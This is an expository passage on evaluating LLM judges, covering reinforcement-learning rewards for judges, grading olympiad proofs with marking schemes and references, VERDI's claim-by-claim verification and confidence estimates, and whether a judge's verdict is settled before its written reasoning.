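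The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. In a stricter version, the judge earned the reward only if it was right in both orders. The table compares ordinary Llama models prompted to judge with the same models after training under the basic reward.

| Test | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5% → 85.7% | 85.4% → 93.3% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 32.3% → 42.0% | 48.6% → 60.0% |
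| Answers with a checkable result | 54.7% → 59.2% | 65.7% → 72.9% |
| Human preferences between chatbots | 56.4% → 60.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% |

The RewardBench results are somewhat inflated because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep. The last two rows fit the pattern from thinking mode. The 70B judge improved by 7 points where answers had a checkable result, but by only 0.4 points at predicting which answer people preferred.

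General training in reasoning improved judging less reliably. The 8B Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts beat the ordinary Llama by more than 12 points in the routing test. But on JudgeBench, where it had to be right with the answers in both orders, it scored 30.5%, slightly below the ordinary model's 32.3%.

The wording of the prompt made little difference after this training. One prompt simply told the judge to think, and another told it to plan the evaluation and then carry out the plan. The resulting 8B judges scored 85.7% and 85.8% on RewardBench, and neither was better on every test. With the simpler prompt, the judge learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses, much like the steps in the four-step prompt.

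The stricter reward again shows that consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. On answers with a checkable result, it cut the share of verdicts that flipped with answer order from 36.8% to 28.7%, but accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used a more detailed reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on a collection of 100,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The judge also scores both answers, and its reward is the sum of four parts:

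- 1 point for the correct format, with deductions for errors
- 2 points for agreeing with GPT-4 on which answer is better (or that they tie), and −1.5 for disagreeing
- 1 point for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 for picking the same winner with scores that differ from GPT-4's by no more than 2 points in total
- 0.2 points for picking the same winner by at least as wide a margin as GPT-4

Suppose GPT-4 gave two answers an 8 and a 5. A judge that gives them a 9 and a 5 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, while one that gives them a 5 and an 8 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The last term of the reward encourages wide margins, which may add to the overconfidence that reasoning already tends to produce.

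On a separate test with human labels, training raised the 7B judge's agreement with people from 64.0% to 78.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate finished examples, reached 73.6% with the same training data. The 3B judge rose from 68.5% to 77.7%. But on the hard set from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the 3B judge's share of conflicting verdicts rose from 68.7% for the original model to 75.7% for the trained one. The researchers attribute the increase to biases in the training data.

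Chen and colleagues also tried adding a reward bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. Overall agreement with people stayed at 78.3%, but F1, which combines how many of the judge's calls are right with how many cases it catches, fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

In both projects, a judge that reaches the right verdict through a false argument gets the same reward as one that finds the real mistake. Later work tries to fix this by rewarding sound reasoning too.

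### From small judges to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest models probably gain less from thinking. Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges have less room to improve because they are already more accurate without thinking. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% on JudgeBench without built-in reasoning, so thinking could add at most 4.4 points.

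*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared low, medium and high reasoning settings for a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b. More reasoning made the model's verdicts only slightly more consistent. Having a judge write a rubric once per question and reuse it for every pair had a larger effect, reducing the rate of conflicting verdicts by 16.1%. The comparison of reasoning settings measured consistency, so it doesn't show how much the higher settings improve accuracy.

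The difference between subjects is more likely to carry over, because it depends on whether the judge can check an answer by working something out. Some questions are still at the edge of a large judge's ability, and thinking may help it as much on those as it helped Qwen3 4B on hard chat.

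## Grading competition mathematics with free reasoning, fixed steps and reference solutions

A competition proof often has no final answer to look up, so a judge has to grade the argument itself. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and similar contests score each proof from 0 to 7. Suppose the problem is to prove that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 3, and a student submits this constructed proof:

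> p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, both factors are even, so p² − 1 is a multiple of 4. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it is not p, so p² − 1 is also a multiple of 6. Since 4 × 6 = 24, p² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

The theorem is true, and so is everything before the last sentence, but the last step fails because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. To repair the proof, the student would have to notice that one of two consecutive even numbers is always a multiple of 4. That makes p² − 1 a multiple of 8, and since 8 and 3 have no common factor, it is a multiple of 24.

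A judge cannot find this mistake by testing the conclusion, because the primes 5, 7 and 11 give 24, 48 and 120, which all fit it. In a longer proof, a false step in the middle can invalidate every later line that relies on it, and judges often miss such steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test on 720 solutions with a wrong intermediate number inserted. Every judge accepted at least 86% of them, whatever the size of the error.

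The judge must also decide how many points to give an incomplete proof. Contest graders use a marking scheme, a rubric that divides a problem's points among the steps of its proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. A proof with a flawed final lemma can get at most 5 points, and one that stops after the second of the four steps can get at most 3.

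Finally, a correct proof may look nothing like the official one. Every prime p above 3 has the form 6k ± 1, so p² − 1 = 12k(3k ± 1). Either k or 3k ± 1 is even, so 24 divides p² − 1. This proof doesn't factor p² − 1 into (p − 1)(p + 1) or mention divisibility by 8.

Software can check whether a proof is correct if someone translates it into a formal language such as Lean, but Ma and colleagues (2025) called automatic translation brittle. Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that a Lean proof needs a judge only to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one. But Lean does not award partial credit, so an incomplete proof still needs a grader.

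### One gap under three methods

The table shows how a judge might treat the student's proof under each method. The outputs are invented.

| Method | What the judge might write | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | The factorisation is right, the proof justifies both 4 and 6, and p = 5 and p = 7 give 24 and 48. The proof is short but complete. | Nothing makes the judge test the last inference. |
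| Fixed steps, including "test each inference on other numbers" | 12 is a multiple of 4 and of 6 but not of 24, so the last inference fails. | The steps don't specify how many points the gap costs. |
| Comparison with a reference | The reference reaches a multiple of 8. This proof reaches only a multiple of 4, so a factor of 2 is missing. | The judge might also penalize the 6k ± 1 proof, which never mentions 8. |

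A judge reasoning freely could also find the gap, and a judge following fixed steps could carry out the test badly. A marking scheme would determine the score. If it gave 1 point for the factorisation, 2 for showing divisibility by 3, 3 for showing divisibility by 8 and 1 for combining them, the student might get 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4, earning one of the three points for divisibility by 8 by showing divisibility by 4.

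### Structured reasoning and comparison with a reference

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) compares these approaches on two collections of proofs graded by people. The first, IMO-GradingBench, comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) and contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. The second, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, uses problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

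Unconstrained reasoning often made the judges less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with human grades. Structured reasoning restored the lost agreement and often raised it above what the judges achieved without written reasoning. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

The loss of consistency may come from the judge testing the student's proof differently from run to run. It might try the number 12 in one run and give the proof a 4, then try a few primes in another and give it a 7. A prescribed test for each inference would remove some of that variation.

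Comparative prompting, in which the judge compares the solution with a reference in a single call, was the most reliable method. It is similar to MT-Bench's reference-guided prompt. Its correlation with human grades ranked first on three of the five models and in the top three on the other two, but these ranks don't show how large its lead was.

Three methods that use several model calls did consistently worse than simpler strategies: G-Eval, in which a model writes the evaluation steps in advance; Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts a response, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises; and debate, in which several copies of a model argue before settling on a verdict. In these methods, the model works mostly on text it wrote itself, and a judge that accepts "4 × 6 = 24" the first time may easily accept it again when it checks its own work.

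### The best strategy in hindsight

Comparative prompting was the best choice on average, but not necessarily for every problem. *Mixture of Graders* (2026) extends the comparison to 13 strategies and uses a Putnam collection of 500 problems and 1,000 human-annotated solutions. On 76% of problems, another strategy did better than the best fixed strategy.

That figure can be calculated only after a person has graded the proofs, when a judge is no longer needed. Suppose three strategies give a proof 3, 5 and 6 points, and the human grade is 5. The second strategy was the best, but a developer could not have known that without the human grade.

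Chance also inflates the figure. If all 13 strategies were equally good and made unrelated errors, each would come closest to the human grade on only 1 problem in 13, and another strategy would come closest on the other 92%. Real strategies share errors and often tie, so 92% is not an exact baseline, but the 76% figure does not by itself prove that different problems need different strategies.

A better test is whether a program can choose a good grading strategy before anyone grades the proof. The researchers trained a small language model to make this choice, using the scores from every strategy and the human grades. Once trained, this router uses only the problem and the reference solution. On the Putnam collection, it beat the best fixed strategy with every open judge model and reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8%. Because errors are squared, that means the typical error in points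 fell by about 15%, for example from 2 points to 1.7. A router trained on solutions from a Qwen model also worked on solutions from a Mistral model.

Some of the 76% therefore reflects real differences between problems. The router still needs human grades for training, and it never receives the student's solution, so it can't switch strategy when a student solves a problem in an unusual way.

### Five steps in RefGrader

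If extra calls made judges worse in one study, they made a judge much better in another. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs in five steps:

1. Group a set of correct reference solutions by their main ideas.
2. Find the group closest to the student's solution.
3. Break that reference into its main steps.
4. Divide 7 points among those steps to make a rubric.
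5. Look for errors and for contradictions with the reference, then grade the solution with the rubric.

Step 2 allows for problems that can be solved in several valid ways. For the problem about primes, a solution that writes p as 6k ± 1 would be matched with a reference solution that does the same, if the collection had one.

The researchers compared this with a single call that contained the problem and the solution but no reference. They also tried a version that supplied a matching reference and left out steps 3 and 4. One set of proofs had 385 solutions to problems from 2025 olympiads and came from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent contests. The researchers removed most of the solutions that had scored zero from this set. The other set had 90 solutions to problems from the IMO shortlist.

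The table gives the average error in points and the quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. An error of 3 points therefore counts nine times as much as an error of 1.

| Grader | MathArena: error | MathArena: kappa | Shortlist: error | Shortlist: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matching reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
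| Matching reference and rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Same, with more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |

The single call did badly even compared with giving every MathArena solution the average score, which would have produced an error of 1.87. The judge could separate complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3 points, so it overrated solutions that made no progress. The rubric corrected much of this overrating and accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error on MathArena.

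The number of calls does not explain the improvement, since averaging repeated runs of the single-call grader brought no consistent gain on the shortlist problems. The five-step grader assigns its score only in its last call, and most of the earlier calls prepare material for that one. A developer can run steps 1, 3 and 4 once per problem and reuse the results, which leaves two calls for each new solution.

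The single-call prompt tells the judge to analyse the proof step by step, but its output format puts the score before the analysis. Any reasoning behind the score therefore had to come from Gemini's thinking mode.

### What a marking scheme adds

RefGrader has no version that gives the grader only a ready-made rubric and a reference solution in a single call. Ma and colleagues tested this setup. Their collection, ProofBench, has 435 solutions by three models to 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts used the schemes as guides while still giving credit for other valid approaches. When two experts graded the same solution, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

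The table shows the average error in points for judges that graded each proof in a single call.

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
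| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference solution helped every judge, which fits the result for comparative prompting, but a marking scheme helped more. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme reduced the error only for o3. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the material it receives. Their figures don't fully support that ranking, since DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme was more accurate than o3 without one.

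The judge also used the same marking scheme as the human graders, an advantage that a developer may not be able to reproduce. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its accuracy fell. Two reasonable schemes can divide the points differently, so one might give the student's proof about primes 4 points and another 3.

Without a reference solution and grading scheme, o3 scored weak proofs too high. Providing both lowered its scores by an average of 1.7 points for proofs that experts had scored from 0 to 2, and raised them by an average of 0.8 points for good proofs, which experts had scored from 5 to 7.

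### Extra stages without extra information

Ma and colleagues then divided the grading into two stages. The judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its main errors, then used that list to choose a score from 0 to 7. It had the reference solution and the marking scheme in both stages.

The average error rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3, but fell from 1.37 to 1.25 for o4-mini and from 1.36 to 1.30 for DeepSeek-R1. Each change is within the margin of error for a single result. A three-stage version, in which the judge graded the proof, criticized its own grade and then gave a final one, reduced o3's error from 1.11 to 1.06 and slightly increased o4-mini's.

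RefGrader's stages gave the judge a relevant reference and a rubric it would otherwise have lacked, whereas the stages in this study had the judge go over the same material again. That difference probably explains most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. It also fits the poor results for Chain-of-Verification and debate. The number of calls is a poor guide to whether a pipeline will help, so a developer should ask what new information each call provides.

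Stricter instructions also had mixed effects. When told to follow the marking scheme literally, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 0.1 points each, while o3 got worse by about the same amount. The researchers suggest that when judges are free to interpret the scheme, a strong one can match an unusual proof to it, but a weaker one gives too much credit.

Their final grader, ProofGrader, keeps the single call with the reference solution, the marking scheme and flexible instructions, and takes the median score from five runs of o3. Using the median lowered the average error to 0.93, from 0.98 for a typical single run. ProofGrader still gave too much credit to some proofs that copied the structure of the marking scheme but relied on false central claims. The student's proof about primes is a small example of such a proof, with the expected factorisation, divisibility claims and conclusion.

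### Newer judges on proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested more recent models. They took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted errors that matched particular deductions in the marking schemes, producing 48 proofs. Two experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best result without them was 0.53.

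The extra material helped on average, but some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the experts without it. The researchers found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

Taking the most common grade from 16 runs improved agreement by only about 5% over a single run, partly because a low temperature kept the runs similar. A method called MABGrader improved it more. The judge first writes a justification for each possible grade from 0 to 7. It then rates the fairness of one justified grade per round for 16 rounds, and a program assigns more of the later rounds to grades that have received high ratings or few ratings.

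MABGrader raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with a majority vote of 16 runs using ProofGrader's prompt. Kappa for DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. So extra calls can help without new outside information, at least when they make the judge consider grades it would not have proposed. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison used only 48 proofs from six problems. The method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme.

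### Pass or fail instead of seven points

Judges do better when they only have to decide whether a proof passes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges reference proofs and rubrics for 200 items from IMO-GradingBench. Three open models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma-4 31B, agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and cost up to 100 times less.

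Pass-or-fail verdicts are less useful for choosing the best of several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different judges to pick one proof per problem. Experts gave the proofs chosen by ProofGrader an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a pass-or-fail judge. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

A pass-or-fail judge cannot rank two proofs that both fail. In one example from Ma and colleagues, experts gave a proof for an IMO 2025 problem 6 out of 7, and the judge using the full scale gave it the same score. The pass-or-fail judge found one incorrect inequality and one false side claim and rejected the proof, giving it the same grade as a blank page.

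## Checking an answer claim by claim with VERDI

A marking scheme breaks a proof into parts that a judge can check one at a time. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) did something similar for ordinary prose with VERDI ("Verification-Decomposed Inference"). The judge's steps are almost all accuracy checks, and a program then uses what the judge wrote to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right.

The researchers tried the method on a company's system that writes text about job seekers. To decide whether the text describes a person accurately, the judge follows three steps:

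1. Extract each specific claim about the job seeker.
2. Look for evidence in the résumé and label the claim verified, fabricated or not found (for claims it cannot check).
3. Answer yes if every claim is verified and no if any claim is fabricated.

Their invented example has three claims:

| Claim in the text | Evidence in the résumé | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Python developer with 5 years' experience | "Python 2019-2024" | Verified |
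| Led a cross-functional team of 12 | No mention of leading a team | Fabricated |
| Certified AWS Solutions Architect | Certificate dated 2023 | Verified |

The second claim makes the verdict "no". A judge that formed only an overall impression could easily pass this text, because most of it is true.

The judge never checks a claim that it leaves off the list, so the method depends on good extraction. Models seem to copy claims accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. One claim misstated its response, and 13 more made sense only with the surrounding text. These figures don't cover claims that the model missed.

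### Accuracy against a single question

Qi, Dantsev and Sun compared these steps with asking the judge a single holistic question, such as whether the attributed claims are accurate, and requesting a brief analysis. On four rubrics with 476 samples each, the claim-by-claim steps raised accuracy by between 0.2 percentage points (one verdict) and 10.0 points (about 48 verdicts). The gains were largest where the judge had to check evidence.

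The holistic prompt was also much shorter, so some of the gain may come from more detailed instructions. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) removed most of that difference by comparing claim lists with an equally detailed holistic rubric. The judges decided whether a reference answer supported another answer fully, partly or not at all.

On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, listing the answer's claims beat the holistic rubric by 0.5 to 3.3 points, depending on the judge. On ASQA, where the faulty answers left out half of the reference's content, it did much worse:

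| What the judge does | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the answer's claims and checks them | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Applies the holistic rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Lists the reference's claims and looks for them in the answer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

A list of the answer's claims doesn't show what the answer omits. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed the answer's claims, and 87% when it listed the reference's claims. In a smaller test, adding an instruction to consider completeness did not close the gap with the holistic rubric.

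VERDI's résumé check is only for checking whether the claims are true, so a list of the answer's claims is a suitable starting point. To also check that the answer mentions every relevant qualification, a developer would need to start from a list of the qualifications.

Zhang's test required the judge to give its verdict before the claim lists, so the lists may not have influenced the verdict. Telling the judge which text to compare with which may have mattered more than having it write the comparison down.

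### Three measures of the written steps

VERDI's program calculates three measures from the judge's output, without calling the judge again:

- Step-Verdict Alignment is the share of the judge's local conclusions that agree with its final verdict.
- Claim-Level Margin describes how strongly the claim labels lean one way. In the researchers' example, two verified claims and one fabricated claim give 2/3.
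- Evidence Grounding Score is the share of checks whose quoted evidence the program can find in the source. The example again gives 2/3, because the judge had nothing to quote for the missing team.

Suppose a judge checks four claims, labels three fabricated and one verified, and then answers "yes, the text is accurate". Three of the four local conclusions contradict the verdict, so

Step-Verdict Alignment = 1/4 = 0.25

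This low value is a good warning, because under VERDI's rule even one fabricated claim requires a "no".

Now suppose the judge labels three claims verified and one fabricated, and answers "no". Three of the four local conclusions again conflict with the verdict, so a simple count again gives 0.25, even though the judge applied the rule correctly this time. The measure weighs every check equally, but under the rule a single fabricated claim is enough to require a "no". A program could distinguish the two cases by applying the rule directly to the labels.

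The researchers' own example shows how ambiguous the count is. They give its alignment as 0.67 and say that two steps agree with "no". By a simple count, only the fabricated claim does, which would make the alignment 0.33.

A judge's verdict can contradict its own findings. Xu had four judges list the evidence for and against a claim, then return a verdict in a new call that included the list. On claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list contained evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly chose one side 33 times, and its list contained evidence for the other side in 23 of them.

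Making the list did help GPT-5.6 Terra, which chose a side on 18% of the conflicting claims instead of 29%. But it also wrongly labeled 20% of one-sided claims as conflicting, up from 9%. Much of the apparent improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more often.

### From the measures to a confidence estimate

VERDI combines the three measures with simpler features, including the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words, for seven in total. A logistic regression gives each feature x a weight w and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the verdict is right:

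confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ w × x

The program learns the weights and the constant b from verdicts that people have already marked right or wrong. VERDI needs these labelled examples but no extra judge calls.

The researchers evaluated these estimates with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random confidence gives 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong verdicts tend to get higher confidence than correct ones.

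AUROC measures how well a judge's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, not how often the judge is right. Suppose three correct verdicts have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. Pairing each correct verdict with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

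The table gives VERDI's AUROC on three public datasets. SummEval contains the summaries used to test G-Eval, FEVER contains general factual claims with evidence, and SciFact contains scientific claims.

| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.681 | 0.699 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.654 | 0.648 | – |
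| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.637 | 0.560 | – |

Most of these values are useful but far from perfect. The lowest, 0.560, varied by about 0.19 between parts of the data, so it could easily be due to chance. On samples of 500, VERDI scored higher than a method that generates five reasoning texts per verdict, slightly on SummEval (0.667 against 0.652) and clearly on FEVER (0.737 against 0.582).

A developer can use the estimates to decide which verdicts a person should review. On one company rubric, which covers details such as dates and quantities, GPT-5.4-mini was right 83.7% of the time. Sending the least certain 22.9% of its verdicts to a reviewer would catch 87.7% of the errors and leave the rest 97.1% accurate. About six in ten of the reviewed verdicts would be wrong. These figures use the cut-off that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so a cut-off fixed in advance might do worse on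 new data.

The three structural measures explain less of this success than one would expect from their names. On the company's data, the surface features, such as length and hedging, scored 0.843 on their own, while all seven features together scored 0.832. Step-Verdict Alignment alone scored 0.698 on that data and 0.529 on FEVER, which is barely better than guessing.

The surface features do not transfer well to other data. Weights learned from the company's data scored 0.517 on SummEval. Weights learned on FEVER did better elsewhere, scoring 0.761 on the company's data and 0.623 on SummEval. A developer with a new task should probably label some verdicts from that task instead of reusing weights learned on another.

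### Why not read the verdict's own probability?

The probability of the judge's verdict token, the obvious alternative, is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right, because the written reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then. The score distributions described earlier narrowed for the same reason. More than 99.4% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities were above 0.999. On FEVER, 95% of the probabilities for its wrong verdicts were also above 0.999.

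Xu measured the same saturation in gpt-oss-120b. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge wrongly chose one side of conflicting evidence, and "conflicting" was never among its 20 most likely tokens. Asking for a single letter instead didn't help, because the main alternatives to that letter were punctuation marks and word fragments rather than the other verdicts.

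Saturated probabilities can still rank verdicts, since 0.99999 is higher than 0.9999 and AUROC depends only on order. For the Qwen judges, however, the ranking was worse than random, with AUROCs from 0.325 to 0.494. On the company's rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities held up better:

| Rubric | Token probability | VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text make any claims about the person? | 0.912 | 0.806 |
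| Are those claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Do specific details match the source? | 0.706 | 0.915 |
| Are the chosen skills relevant? | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Is the text logically plausible? | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Does it avoid overpromising? | 0.602 | 0.459 |

VERDI's advantage is clearest in the second and third rows, where the judge compares claims with a document.

Many developers cannot get token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that only 23% of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them unless reasoning is turned off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow developers to turn it off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the setting that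 requests them as ignored. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt reports that neither model returns them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

Moving an open model to a host that supplies the probabilities can change its verdicts. Xu had to make this move with gpt-oss-120b. Both hosts used the same prompt and claims and were set to pick the most probable token, but the model's verdicts differed between them on 22% of the claims.

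### When stricter checks seem less accurate

In some cases, stricter checks lowered the judge's measured accuracy on the company's data and revealed outdated labels. A judge that applies the current standard is marked wrong when it disagrees with a label based on an older one.

Suppose a company once let its system round four years of experience up to five, and later banned this. If 10 of 100 test texts are still labeled "accurate" under the old policy, a judge that perfectly enforces the new policy scores 90%, while one that accepts the rounding can score 100%. A developer who looked only at the totals would wrongly choose the judge that accepts the rounding.

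Disagreements between the judge and the labels are a good place to look for bad labels, but correcting only those labels would favour the judge, because mistakes shared by both would remain. A fairer check would also relabel a random sample of the cases where the judge and the labels agree, without showing the reviewer the judge's verdicts.

In Zhang's comparison, which method looked best depended on the standard for accepting an answer. Zhang relabelled 60 of the test answers by hand and accepted nine that the original labels called incomplete. One correctly said that the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified on December 6, 1865, but did not mention its passage, which the reference also covered. Under the new labels, checking the answer's claims came first for every judge and checking coverage of the reference came last, the reverse of the original order. The leads over the holistic rubric were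 only one or two answers, and one person wrote the new labels, so the reversal is weak evidence of which standard most people would prefer.

### Where the estimates fail

VERDI's results on the company's system are hard to verify because the data are private. Some are also based on very few errors. GPT-5.4-mini was right on 99.6% of 471 verdicts about whether a text made any claims and on 99.4% of 475 verdicts about grammar. The AUROCs on those rubrics, 0.902 and 0.977, therefore depend on how the program ranked about two wrong verdicts for the first and three for the second.

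Rubrics about style and integrity often have no separate claims for the judge to check. Whether a sentence overpromises depends on its tone and emphasis, and a judge may reach that verdict without quoting anything. VERDI scored 0.459 on that rubric with GPT-4.1-mini, which is worse than guessing, while asking the judge how confident it was scored 0.735.

Even on factual claims, a judge can make a mistake early and stay consistent with it. If it misreads "Python 2019-2021" as five years of experience, it will label the claim verified and pass the text, with perfect alignment. On FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8. No measure of agreement between the steps and the verdict can catch such errors, though checking the source again might.

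High alignment also does not show that the checks produced the verdict. A judge that had already decided to pass a text could label every claim "verified" to match that decision. VERDI's prompt puts the final answer before the analysis in its list of output fields. If the judge fills them in that order without thinking first, every check comes after the verdict, and the alignment can still be 1. To learn whether the checks affect the verdict, an experimenter has to change them and see whether the verdict changes.

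## Whether the verdict is settled before the steps are written

A judge that writes its steps before its verdict may still have settled on the verdict first. In the car example, it might lean towards passing the answer of 50 km/h as soon as it reads that answer, then write the hollow check because it supports a pass. Or it might have no leaning until it works out that the trip averages 48 km/h. The two accounts predict different results when an experimenter alters the steps or examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

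| Experiment | If the steps produce the verdict | If the verdict comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the verdict before the reasons | Many verdicts change | Verdicts stay the same |
| Remove the steps | Many verdicts change | Verdicts stay the same |
| Replace the steps with ones that point the other way | The verdict follows the new steps | The verdict stays the same |
| Read the activations before the first step | The verdict is hard to predict | The verdict is easy to predict |

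Mixed cases are also possible. A judge can start out leaning towards one verdict and change to another when the steps it writes contradict the first. The initial leaning can also bias the steps, by making the judge more likely to write reasons that favour one verdict, even though the steps then determine the verdict.

### Reasons first or score first

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradiction, on a scale from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). They varied only the output the prompt asked for. The table gives average scores for three of the models when the prompt supplied a blank output template.

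| Requested output | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 4.03 | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 4.66 | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.78 | 5.34 | 7.54 |

With the June version of GPT-4, adding reasons after the score changed the average score by 0.13, while putting them first raised it by more than 2 points. We should expect this if the written reasons influence the score. The reasons were similar in both orders, so GPT-4 gave much the same criticism with a score of 3 as with a score of 5.

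The higher scores were harsher judgments, but the study did not compare them with human ratings to check whether they were more accurate. The prompt contained special rules, including one to prioritize the number of problems over their impact. When the researchers removed these rules in a smaller test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the output formats shrank. Writing the reasons first may therefore have helped the models apply the rules.

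The November version of GPT-4 did not show the effect of order. With the blank template, it gave higher scores when it was asked for reasons, even if they came after the score. When the prompt instead included a sample output with a score of 5, requesting reasons after the score lowered the average from 8.18 to 7.55. In both cases the request itself must have mattered, as in Chiang and Lee's test of ChatGPT, because the model had not yet written the reasons when it gave the score.

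In an essay-grading experiment that did use human scores, putting the score before the rationale worked better. Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, trained a small model called RaDME on about 13,000 student essays to score traits such as content and organization and write a rationale for each score. The table gives the model's average agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

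| What RaDME writes | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Score only | 0.664 |
| Rationale, then score | 0.682 |
| Score, then rationale | 0.711 |

RaDME writes its rationale after it scores an essay, so the rationale cannot have improved that score. The gain from 0.664 to 0.711 must have come from training, where learning to write rationales also improved the model's scores.

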